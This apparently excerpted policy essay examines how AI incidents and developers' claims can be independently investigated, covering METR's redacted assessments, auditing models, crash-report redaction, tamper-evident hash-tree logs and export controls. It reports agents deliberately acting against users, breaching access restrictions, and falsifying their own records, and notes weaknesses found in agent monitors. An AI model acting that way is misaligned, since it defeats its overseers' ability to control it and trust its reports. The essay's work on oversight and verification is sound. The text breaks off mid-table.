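METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction summary very different from the one in August. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

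The index figures are public, and their spread still shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of method. METR's opinion is also some evidence, since METR has relevant skills and Anthropic did not pay for the opinion. But METR cautions that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same files. "About twice as fast" is best read as one well-informed opinion, and the 80% figure as a guess that readers have little means of checking.

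Mowshowitz (2026) went further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, taking the report as confirmation of what was already obvious. He wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Any such extrapolation depends on what is driving the speedup and whether it will last, which the redactions make especially hard for outsiders to determine.

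METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

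The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the doubt expressed in the longer version. Because no redaction mark showed the omission, it took someone who had read both versions to notice it.

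The redaction summary also gave legislators something specific to ask about. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the missing material. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company had refused the committee evidence that METR, a nonprofit, had seen.

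Anthropic could have offered to let a technical adviser chosen by the committee read the evidence on the same terms as METR. That would have tested METR's interpretation without publishing anything. The company could reply that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and METR's experience gives this some support. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

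METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit the damage from a leak. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects the AI company's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues able to catch the researchers' mistakes.

### Giving the auditors a desk

Investigators who visit a company only after an incident cannot determine whether it kept its promises beforehand. Support for keeping auditors inside AI companies grew in September 2026, when scientists and executives in the industry argued for slowing AI development and people began to discuss how outsiders could verify that a company had slowed down.

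Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment that month. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge allows a company to choose an auditor it expects to be sympathetic.

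Embedded auditors would be useful in an incident because they would already know the company's systems and staff, and could ask for logs before anyone deleted them. METR's *Updates* describe two short stays in 2026, each about three weeks long, in which outsiders tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents and found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies.

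Inspectors who stay at one site for a long time can become too sympathetic to the companies they inspect. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at US nuclear power plants, normally moves them within seven years. Those inspectors also work for the government, and the plant cannot remove them. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, and an evaluator who wants to keep working there has the same reason to be tactful as METR had at OpenAI.

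### What would an auditor audit against?

Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks much of this talk of auditing is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public, because nobody can develop good standards by relying on private judgments.

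Her objection applies strongly to assessments like the one in November, in which METR had to decide for itself what the evidence meant, but less to the basic facts of an incident. For example, OpenAI's statement that its agent reached no individual Medicare records is specific enough for an examiner to compare with the logs. Explaining why the agent entered the portal would be much harder to standardize.

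Others have started proposing standards anyway. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper he wrote with a large group of co-authors, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest level resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow. The highest is meant to be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries that do not trust each other. A scale like this could stop a company from calling both a six-day visit and a year of unrestricted access "independent".

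For incidents, METR has set out what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal, which METR published the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to

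- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior;
- read complete transcripts;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents; and
- ideally, retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared.

In the August investigation, the investigators had the transcripts and some conversations with staff to work from. They could not run the main model or examine the causes in training. They could therefore determine what the agents had been trying to do, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it, or whether the company's fixes would work.

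Such investigations also take a lot of labor. In a May 2026 report on several companies, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If each incident needed three investigators for two months, investigating all of them would take 22 people a year, and METR lists 27 technical staff. Investigators would have to limit themselves to a few serious or instructive cases, which someone other than the companies should choose.

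### Would an investigation board do better?

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, is a common model for the independent investigations that GovAI recommends. It can subpoena records and take possession of the wreckage. Manufacturers contribute their engineers' knowledge as "parties" to the investigation, but the Board writes the report. In 2024 the Board cut Boeing off from information about an investigation after the company shared unpublished details with reporters.

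The Board may publish trade secrets when this is necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the owner a chance to object. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, made the final decision on what METR could publish. The Board cannot order repairs, and courts may not use its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from giving a frank account.

A board without these powers can still be useful. In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts that could not compel anyone to testify. It investigated a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. Microsoft had published a likely explanation for the theft and later realized it was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. In its report, the board called Microsoft's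 security culture inadequate.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed that board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. To make an AI investigation board harder to abolish, Congress would have to create it by statute, though the empty seats at the nuclear safety board show that a statute doesn't guarantee that seats will be filled.

### How METR's access compares with a cleared auditor's

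The table applies the eight conditions for a cleared auditor to METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

| Condition | How far METR's access met it |
|---|---|
| A legal right to the evidence | Not met; each company could have refused |
| Admission by someone other than the operator | Not met; the companies issued the invitations |
| Secure money and filled posts | Mostly met, apart from the free computing |
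| Free choice of what to examine | Not met at OpenAI; broader at Anthropic, but on one subject |
| Preserved logs and the exact system that ran | Partly met at OpenAI, which kept most logs but locked away the main model |
| Enough technical skill | Met, though AI agents did much of the reading at OpenAI |
| A right to publish conclusions and refusals | Largely met for conclusions and for the existence of redactions |
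| A duty on someone to respond | Not met, although Anthropic revised earlier reports after criticism |

The nuclear safety board has statutory authority and can issue subpoenas, yet the Energy Department has kept it out of safety meetings. METR has no legal right to access, but OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts, probably in part because OpenAI badly needed outside credibility after a public scandal. A company whose incident nobody has noticed has no such need, so voluntary access will tend to produce investigations of events the public already knows about.

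In the test case, a team like METR's at the developer could check part of the engineer's complaint without seeing the classified log. It could search the training records for signs that the developer had rewarded finishing tasks over respecting limits. It could also give the same model invented parts records with gaps and see whether the model bypassed a restriction to fill them. If the model did, the developer's other customers would have good reason to act, whatever had happened on the military network.

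The team could not confirm that the same cause explained the behavior of the command's agent. The Defense Department's inspector general could read the log but might lack the skill to interpret it, so the team and the inspector general would need to compare findings through someone with a clearance and access to the training records. The developer would also have to let the team in, but if the command has classified the incident, the managers who could invite the team may not know there is anything to investigate.

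## Redacted reports, public summaries and tamper-evident records

Anyone who reads a secret log, whether an inspector general or a METR investigator, can usually publish only part of it. The table compares four ways to publish part of a log.

| Form of release | What it preserves | What it loses | Who should make the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction, which blacks out passages | The original wording, with visible gaps | Whatever is in the gaps, often the cause | The owner proposes them; someone with no stake in the secret decides |
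| Summary at a lower classification | The course of events and the cause, if the writer is candid | The original wording, and any sign of where something is missing | A cleared person who did not run the system |
| Pooled statistics | How often something happens | Causes, and who was responsible | The office that collects the reports, under fixed rules |
| Delayed release | The whole record, if it survives | Its value as a warning | A rule that sets the date or event in advance |

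Public summaries are harder to check than redacted reports or tamper-evident records because a summary can read smoothly even when something has been left out. US criminal courts have a useful test under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which allows prosecutors to offer an unclassified summary in place of a classified document. The judge can compare the two, and accepts the summary only if it leaves the defendant substantially as able to mount a defense as the document would.

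A cleared auditor could similarly ask whether a reader of an incident summary would take the same precautions as a reader of the log. The military command's announcement in the test case, that an agent exceeded its permissions and the cause has been corrected, does not meet this standard. It would come much closer if it added that the agent had lacked data, had exploited a flaw in another company's program to get it, and might do so again because nobody had ruled out a cause in its training.

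### What carmakers may black out

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports on driverless cars and advanced driver assistance since 2021. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect in June 2025. They apply if the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to the hospital, that an airbag deployed, or that a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if the crash leads to a tow-away, and many lesser crashes go into monthly reports.

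A company may claim confidentiality for only three items on the form:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for;
- the narrative, a description of the crash in the company's own words.

NHTSA warns companies that it will publish almost everything else and gives "no assurance" of privacy. It cites *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court case in which such an assurance helped make information confidential. To hide part of the narrative, a company must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA its reasons, a full version and a public version. NHTSA may reject the claim, but it keeps the words hidden while it decides.

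In practice, a company can withhold nearly everything of interest. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane and another vehicle hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. The public reports confirm that driver assistance was on and the car was standing still. Tesla redacted all three items that companies may redact in both reports, so readers cannot learn why the cars stopped or whether they ran the same software.

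Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that these narratives can be a valuable source for safety researchers and the public. Tesla publishes some of them. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a public account of a Tesla robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour in September 2026. Three reports on two different systems are too few to establish that Tesla publishes the harmless narratives and hides the damaging ones, but NHTSA has the full texts and could check.

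Redaction can also remove all the information from a public document. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about its new driverless car, and that the public version of Tesla's answers contains no information.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) left the crash reporting order unchanged in May, although the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA publishes the data monthly and says it will keep reviewing what companies have marked confidential. A deadline for ruling on each confidentiality claim would help, since companies now have little reason not to overclaim.

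### Totals without mileage

NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from some 110 companies. Pooled figures could reveal a lot about automated driving, but the agency does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, because it uses the reports to spot defects, not to compare companies. If company A has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and company B has 10 in one million, the totals make A look four times worse, although B's crash rate is five times A's.

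Totals of AI incidents would need a similar denominator, such as the number of tasks agents carried out. Even then, developers with poor monitoring would look safer than they are because they would miss more incidents.

Pooled totals can still reveal an individual company's figure. If an exchange published one total for six developers and another for five of them over the same period, a reader could subtract to find the sixth developer's figure. A military total for all control incidents on classified networks would be safer to publish, provided there were enough incidents and the department did not break them down by command.

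### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's later consent order with Cruise, the company gave the agency a video of the whole event the next day, before filing its written report. Neither that report's narrative nor a second report mentioned the dragging.

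In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and write a plan to comply with the reporting order (Fortune, 2024). It also had to meet with NHTSA quarterly for at least two years (Motor Authority, 2024). That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

This omission was worse than Tesla's redactions because nothing in the narrative showed that anything was missing. NHTSA could prove the omission because it had the video. A regulator that receives only a developer's written account of an AI incident has no comparable record to check it against, and if that record is a classified log, the regulator may not be allowed to hold it.

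The current maximum penalty for an incomplete report is $27,874 per day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, far more than Cruise paid.

### When the investigator may publish a trade secret

The National Transportation Safety Board can publish trade secrets to protect health and safety, a broader power than any NHTSA claims. The statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Disclosure, Availability, and Use of Information*, also lets the Board give these secrets to other agencies, to congressional committees and to courts that will protect them. In 2024 Congress extended these powers to other confidential business information.

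The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets out the procedure. A company marks each page it considers confidential. If the Board wants to publish something from those pages, it lets the company comment and gives at least 10 days' notice. It may publish the material when disclosure is necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of the probable cause. The statute lets the Board publish without waiting for comments if the delay would endanger people.

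This division of labor is good because the owner knows best what is secret and the investigator knows which secrets are needed to explain the accident. If a board with this power investigated the test case, it could publish that the developer had rewarded finishing tasks above all else, and leave out the rest of the training method. Companies might respond by volunteering less information, but the Board can subpoena what it needs.

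The power does not extend to classified information. Executive Order 13526 lets anyone request a declassification review of such information and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel, but this can take years.

The Board may not publish cockpit recordings, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when most of the other factual reports come out. An AI investigator could likewise choose which passages of a model's reasoning to publish, whereas OpenAI capped METR's direct quotations at 30. When another country is investigating an accident, the Board withholds its own records until that country issues its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. The two-year limit stops a slow investigation from keeping the records secret indefinitely.

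Different parts of one record can also have different release dates. In the test case, the command could disclose the six-hour delay once it had improved its monitoring, long before it released any maintenance records.

### Locking the log before the argument starts

Delayed release is useful only if the record that eventually comes out is the original. A cryptographic commitment, a short code lodged now that later proves a hidden record is unchanged, can establish this without revealing the record. In the test case it would work as follows:

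1. The command's computer adds a long random value to the log and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters.
2. The command gives the code to an outside office, such as a regulator, which records when it arrived. The command keeps the log and the random value.
3. After an incident, a cleared reader receives the log and the random value and repeats the calculation.
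4. If the result matches the lodged code, the reader has the same log that existed on the day the code arrived. Changing even a comma would have produced a completely different code.

Without the random value, someone who suspected that a short record consisted of the words "detected after six hours" could compute the code for those words and check whether it matched. The outside office needs no clearance because it never sees the log, though the command's security officers would still have to approve sending a code off the network.

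If one code is computed from the whole log at once, a reader must see every entry to check any of them. A hash tree solves this by giving each entry its own code and then combining the codes in pairs until one remains. The example below uses a toy hash function that anyone can check by hand. It multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. Real entries are text, which computers also treat as numbers.

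| Log entry | Entry as a number | Random value | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent finds figures missing | 11 | 62 | 67 |
| 2. Agent meets the access restriction | 24 | 9 | 35 |
| 3. Agent exploits the software flaw | 36 | 77 | 47 |
| 4. Agent opens the closed records | 48 | 30 | 54 |

For entry 3, for example, 3 × 36 + 7 × 77 = 647, which gives 47. The codes of entries 1 and 2 combine to 46, because 3 × 67 + 7 × 35 = 446. The codes of entries 3 and 4 combine to 19. These two results, 46 and 19, combine to 71, the only number the command lodges.

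Suppose the maker of the file-management program needs to see entry 3. The command gives the maker the entry (36), its random value (77), the code for entry 4 (54) and the combined code for entries 1 and 2 (46). The maker computes the code for entry 3 (47), then the combined code for entries 3 and 4 (19), then the final number (71), which matches the lodged number. This confirms that entry 3 is genuine without the maker reading the other three entries. If the command had changed the entry from 36 to 37, the calculation would have given 34 instead of 71.

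The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only 100 possible results, and many different entries share each one. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same code. Hash trees also stay efficient for long logs. Doubling the number of entries adds only one code to the proof, so opening one entry out of a million takes about 20 codes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only three kilobytes. Web browsers already rely on such trees in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes it harder to issue a fraudulent website security certificate unnoticed.

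In the test case, entry 3 itself contains classified file names. The command could give each name its own code before building the tree, much as *Mandato* (2026) proposes for sensitive values in AI agents' logs. The software maker would then see the original entry with codes in place of the names, and a cleared reader could later check the names too. This is better than ordinary redaction because the command could not reword the visible text or change the hidden names without detection. The maker would still need a redaction statement from someone who had read the names to know whether they mattered.

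The command has to lodge codes often. If it lodged one a day, it might be able to rewrite the record of the whole incident after the alarm and before the next code was due. If it lodged one every hour, the record of the agent's break-in, six hours before the alarm, would already be locked. An outside office also has to hold the codes. Amazon's cloud service, for example, can show customers that nobody has changed its activity logs, but they have to trust Amazon. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that this arrangement fails when the operator is a party to the dispute.

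### A sealed log can still be false

A commitment proves that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026), but not that the record was true or complete. If the agent's break-in never reached the log, the code will still match and the cleared reader will find nothing wrong. AI agents have falsified records, so an operator can also commit to a false log without knowing it is false.

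*Mandato* argues that an auditor with the log and its timestamped codes can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator, but this is true only of entries that reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. Linking the entries with hashes exposed none of them when the software running the agent kept its own log, while a separate log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

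According to the same paper, one authentic entry showing a forbidden action can disprove a claim that an agent stayed within its limits, if the record of what the agent was allowed to do is complete, but confirming the claim takes independent records that would have revealed any violation. In the test case, the system that stored the closed records could keep its own list of who opened them, where the agent couldn't reach it. The command should lodge codes for both logs, and an auditor should compare them.

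Some commenters on the crash reporting order asked NHTSA for independent verification, and the agency declined in May. It said that "cryptographic audit ledgers" were design standards beyond the scope of a reporting order, and that verification would delay the reports. The objection about scope is reasonable, but commitments would cause little delay, because a company can compute a code in seconds and send it with its first report. The agency would need to check the code only if a dispute arose.

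### From warheads to AI models

Commitments still require someone to read the secret eventually. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so in principle no outsider has to read the secret. Cryptographers invented these proofs in the 1980s, and in 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston adapted the idea to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors need to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design.

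One proposal for verifying nuclear warheads is to fire neutrons through the inspected object at a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host country secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead would add 300 at one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads 700. A genuine warhead then produces 1,000 at every detector, which reveals nothing about its shape. A fake that added 350 at that detector would produce 1,050.

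The host might cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. So the inspectors also test a warhead they already trust, for example one taken from a deployed missile, and choose at random which set of detectors goes with which object. A host that had prepared one set for the fake would have a 50% chance of being caught in each test, and about a 3% chance of escaping five times in a row.

For AI, the hidden object is usually the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts current methods by what they prove: that a particular model produced an output, that a developer carried out training as claimed, or that the training or the finished model has some property. With ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about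 the data and weights and receive answers with proofs.

A developer could use such a proof to show how a repaired model scored on an auditor's tests without handing over the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the tests, so the developer cannot adjust the model to pass them. This resembles the inspectors' random choice of detectors.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* reports that proving the main operations on a text of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, took 131 seconds. Checking the proof took less than half a second. If proving time grew only in proportion to length, a 500,000-token agent log would take about 36 hours, and frontier models are probably many times larger. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the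 Model* (2026) concludes that such proofs still require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) finds them best suited to on-demand audits, which would include investigations after an incident.

Secure hardware is an alternative that takes fewer resources. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and then sign a statement of which program ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* describes safety tests that run this way. An auditor can confirm which model took which test and that nobody altered the results, without seeing the weights. In the test case, the hardware could also sign a record of which version of the model was running, so the developer could not later give investigators a version that behaves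 better.

The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and design instead of the operator. In 2025 researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from sealed areas on Intel and AMD processors. They needed physical access to the machine, and a military command or an AI company has that access to its own servers.

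## Reporting accidents under export controls

Export controls may bar some of the investigators from reading a log even after someone has trimmed it for release. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military equipment and large rockets. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) include controls on advanced chips. Rocket and satellite companies have had to explain accidents under these rules for decades.

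### When a conversation is an export

Both sets of rules cover information as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, part of the EAR, counts "oral or written exchanges" with a foreign person as a release of technology, so a phone call about a failed part can be an export. This can be true even of a call within the United States, because the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export* defines giving technology or source code to a foreign person there as a "deemed export". The ITAR treat technical data the same way, according to the text on the customs website CustomsMobile. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

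The EAR and the ITAR differ on which country receives a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the EAR use the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to CustomsMobile, the ITAR count every country where the person holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship. If an engineer was born in China, became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a temporary visa, telling her about technology controlled under the EAR is an export to Canada, but telling her about a missile part is an export to both Canada and China. The United States bans arms exports to China.

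Export controls can exclude engineers from an investigation team. Suppose 30% of a developer's engineers are foreign persons, and only the three engineers who worked on a particular training run can explain an incident. If they were assigned to the run regardless of nationality, the chance that all three may read the controlled data without a license is 0.7³, or about 34%.

The ITAR's definition of technical data, reproduced in the University of New Orleans' *Export Definitions*, includes information required to operate, repair, test or maintain a military item. The ITAR also restrict "defense services", which in an older text, EPIC's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, include helping foreign persons to use or repair such an item. An American expert can therefore break the rules by helping a foreign team find a fault in its own military equipment, even when working only from that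 team's data.

Publication removes most of these limits. The EAR generally do not apply to unclassified technology that anyone may freely obtain. A company may therefore post an accident analysis on its website without a license, yet need one to show the same analysis in confidence to a foreign regulator. The ITAR also exempt information in the public domain, but the State Department has maintained that a company needs permission to put technical data there.

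### The crash of Intelsat 708

On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B rocket veered off course just after leaving the pad at Xichang, in southwestern China, and hit a hillside about 20 seconds later. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, though some foreigners who had been there suspected many more.

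Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in the rocket's guidance unit. Insurers about to cover another satellite on a Long March rocket wanted independent experts to check this explanation. Loral set up a review committee under one of its own executives. Its members included engineers from Loral and from Hughes, which had built the next satellite, and British and German experts.

The committee met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing. It doubted that the broken wire could explain the whole flight, and suggested looking at another part of the guidance unit, the follow-up frame. In May, Loral sent the committee's preliminary report to China. Chinese engineers later concluded that the follow-up frame had failed.

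Nobody had obtained a State Department license for any of this. Loral and Hughes reported the matter to the department in June 1996, and it became a political scandal two years later. A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated and published a declassified version of its findings in May 1999.

The Cox Report concluded that the companies had helped China find the true cause and had shown its engineers how Western companies diagnose failures. The committee believed this help could also make Chinese missiles more reliable. It thought China could adapt this guidance unit for a mobile intercontinental missile, but would probably choose a better one if it had one.

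Anyone who learns why a rocket crashed also learns how to build a more reliable one. If a missile works 80% of the time, firing two at the same target gives a 96% chance that at least one works. If better diagnosis of failures raises reliability to 95%, a single missile does almost as well as two did before.

Loral replied that the Chinese had already traced the crash to the guidance unit and that the committee had only assessed their work. It said an employee had broken company policy by sending the report before the State Department could review it. The insurers' request was also sensible. People living near Xichang had at least as much interest in a correct diagnosis as the satellite owners did. In December 1999, a group of Stanford scholars argued that the Cox Report contained factual errors and some unwarranted conclusions.

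The government had the stronger legal case because it only had to prove that the companies had given help without a license, not that any missile had improved. It is harder to judge how much China gained, partly because US agencies classified their own assessments of the damage.

Loral settled with the State Department in January 2002 for $20 million, including $6 million it could spend on its own compliance program. In March 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty over 123 alleged violations. These also covered help Hughes had given after another Long March failure in January 1995. A Commerce official had approved some of that help, but the Cox committee found the approval improper. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges.

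In October 1998 Congress passed a law that moved commercial satellites from the EAR to the stricter ITAR. The law also required Americans to get separate approval to help investigate a failed launch abroad, even if the satellite already had an export license, and it placed Defense Department monitors in the investigation. Satellite makers complained that they lost sales to European rivals, which advertised designs free of ITAR parts. In 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites to the EAR but kept help with launch failures under the ITAR.

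The monitors are a better idea than transferring satellites to the ITAR. A monitor can stop an engineer from explaining too much while letting the investigation continue. But somebody must supply enough monitors who understand the technology, and the investigators must wait for them.

### What SpaceX tells the FAA, and what rivals learn

Export rules also affect what Americans learn about American rockets. When SpaceX's Starship fails, the company usually leads the investigation, and the FAA, which licenses commercial launches, supervises it. SpaceX submits a report that identifies the causes and proposes corrective actions, and the FAA decides whether to accept it.

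Starship's first flight, in April 2023, wrecked the launch pad and ended in an explosion. In September, the FAA announced that the final report listed multiple root causes and 63 corrective actions. The agency described some of the actions in general terms, such as redesigning hardware to prevent leaks and fires, but did not release the report because it contained proprietary and export-controlled information. The second flight led to 17 corrective actions, and the seventh, in January 2025, led to 11.

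Counts of corrective actions are nearly useless on their own, since one action may be a new seal and another a redesigned engine. The FAA allowed the eighth flight in March 2025 before it had accepted the report on the seventh, and the eighth spacecraft also broke up. SpaceX attributed the second breakup to a different fault, but readers who knew only the number of corrective actions could not judge whether a fuller investigation of the seventh flight would have caught that fault.

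SpaceX's own published summaries are more useful. After the seventh flight, the company explained that vibrations several times stronger than in testing had strained the propulsion hardware, causing leaks and then fires. Another launch company could take this as a reason to check its own vibration tests, but it would not learn what SpaceX had measured or why SpaceX's predictions had been wrong.

American rivals can't read the full report mainly for commercial reasons, not because of export law. Under eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, sending technical data from one US person to another inside the United States is not an export, so the FAA could let American engineers from other launch companies read the report in a closed room if SpaceX agreed to share its trade secrets. GAO reported in December 2023 that companies had led nearly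 all investigations of commercial launch mishaps and that the FAA had not evaluated how well this worked.

Investigators can disclose more, even about a rocket. After Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014, killing one of its pilots, the National Transportation Safety Board led the investigation and published a detailed report. The copilot had unlocked the movable tail too early, and the company that built the craft had not protected it against a single mistake of this kind. These findings could be useful to other builders of crewed spacecraft but would be of very little use to a missile designer.

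### Confessing an illegal export is not reporting an accident

Section 127.12 of the ITAR encourages a company that may have broken the arms rules by sharing too much data to notify the State Department immediately, and normally gives it 60 days to send a full account. The department may reduce the penalty if the company came forward before the government found out. The company must notify the department if the data went to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

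Section 764.5 of the EAR offers a similar bargain. Changes made in 2024 let companies file short reports on minor violations and take up to 180 days to report serious ones in full. Commerce also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as grounds for a heavier penalty.

These provisions are limited safe harbors for disclosing who sent what to whom without permission, not for reporting what failed in an accident and why. Loral's disclosure in June 1996 concerned the transfer of the committee's report, so it would not have helped another satellite owner decide whether to trust a Long March rocket.

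Sending a good accident report can also create the need for a self-disclosure. A developer that quickly sends a controlled log to a foreign engineer who can stop a dangerous agent may prevent further harm, but then have to report itself for an illegal export. The prospect of a reduced penalty does little to reassure the employee who must quickly decide whether to send the file.

### Exceptions that let safety information cross borders

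Nuclear regulators dealt with this problem in advance. The Energy Department's 10 CFR Part 810, which controls American help to foreign nuclear programs, gives standing permission for help that prevents or corrects a radiological emergency posing a significant danger to people outside the plant. The permission applies only if the emergency cannot be met by other means and the department has received written notice beforehand and does not object.

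A slower route covers operational safety at existing civilian reactors abroad that are under international safeguards. The company notifies the department, which must approve in writing within 45 days. Neither route covers the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment.

In an emergency, then, the company may proceed if the department doesn't respond, but routine safety work must wait for approval. Rules for AI would need both kinds of permission. A warning about an agent that is attacking other companies' servers can't wait 45 days, but a study of the training that produced the agent probably can.

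The rules on hacking tools contain an even closer model. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict technology for developing "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that the wording would also restrict ordinary warnings about software flaws. In 2017 the group excluded "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the restriction, and Commerce adopted these exclusions in 2021. The exclusions cover information sent to whoever is responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix.

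In the test case, these exclusions would help if a foreign company made the file-management program. Once the command had removed the classified file names, export law would allow the company to learn how the agent had used the flaw. A foreign safety institute that wanted to study the agent's behavior would have a weaker claim to them, because it would not be repairing anything.

### Which AI items are controlled in December 2026

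The export rules on AI models have changed repeatedly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which GAO describes as requiring licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The requirement for weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

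The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the earlier rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the control list's entry for model weights. The new rule also tightened chip controls, adding license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

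| Item | Position in December 2026 |
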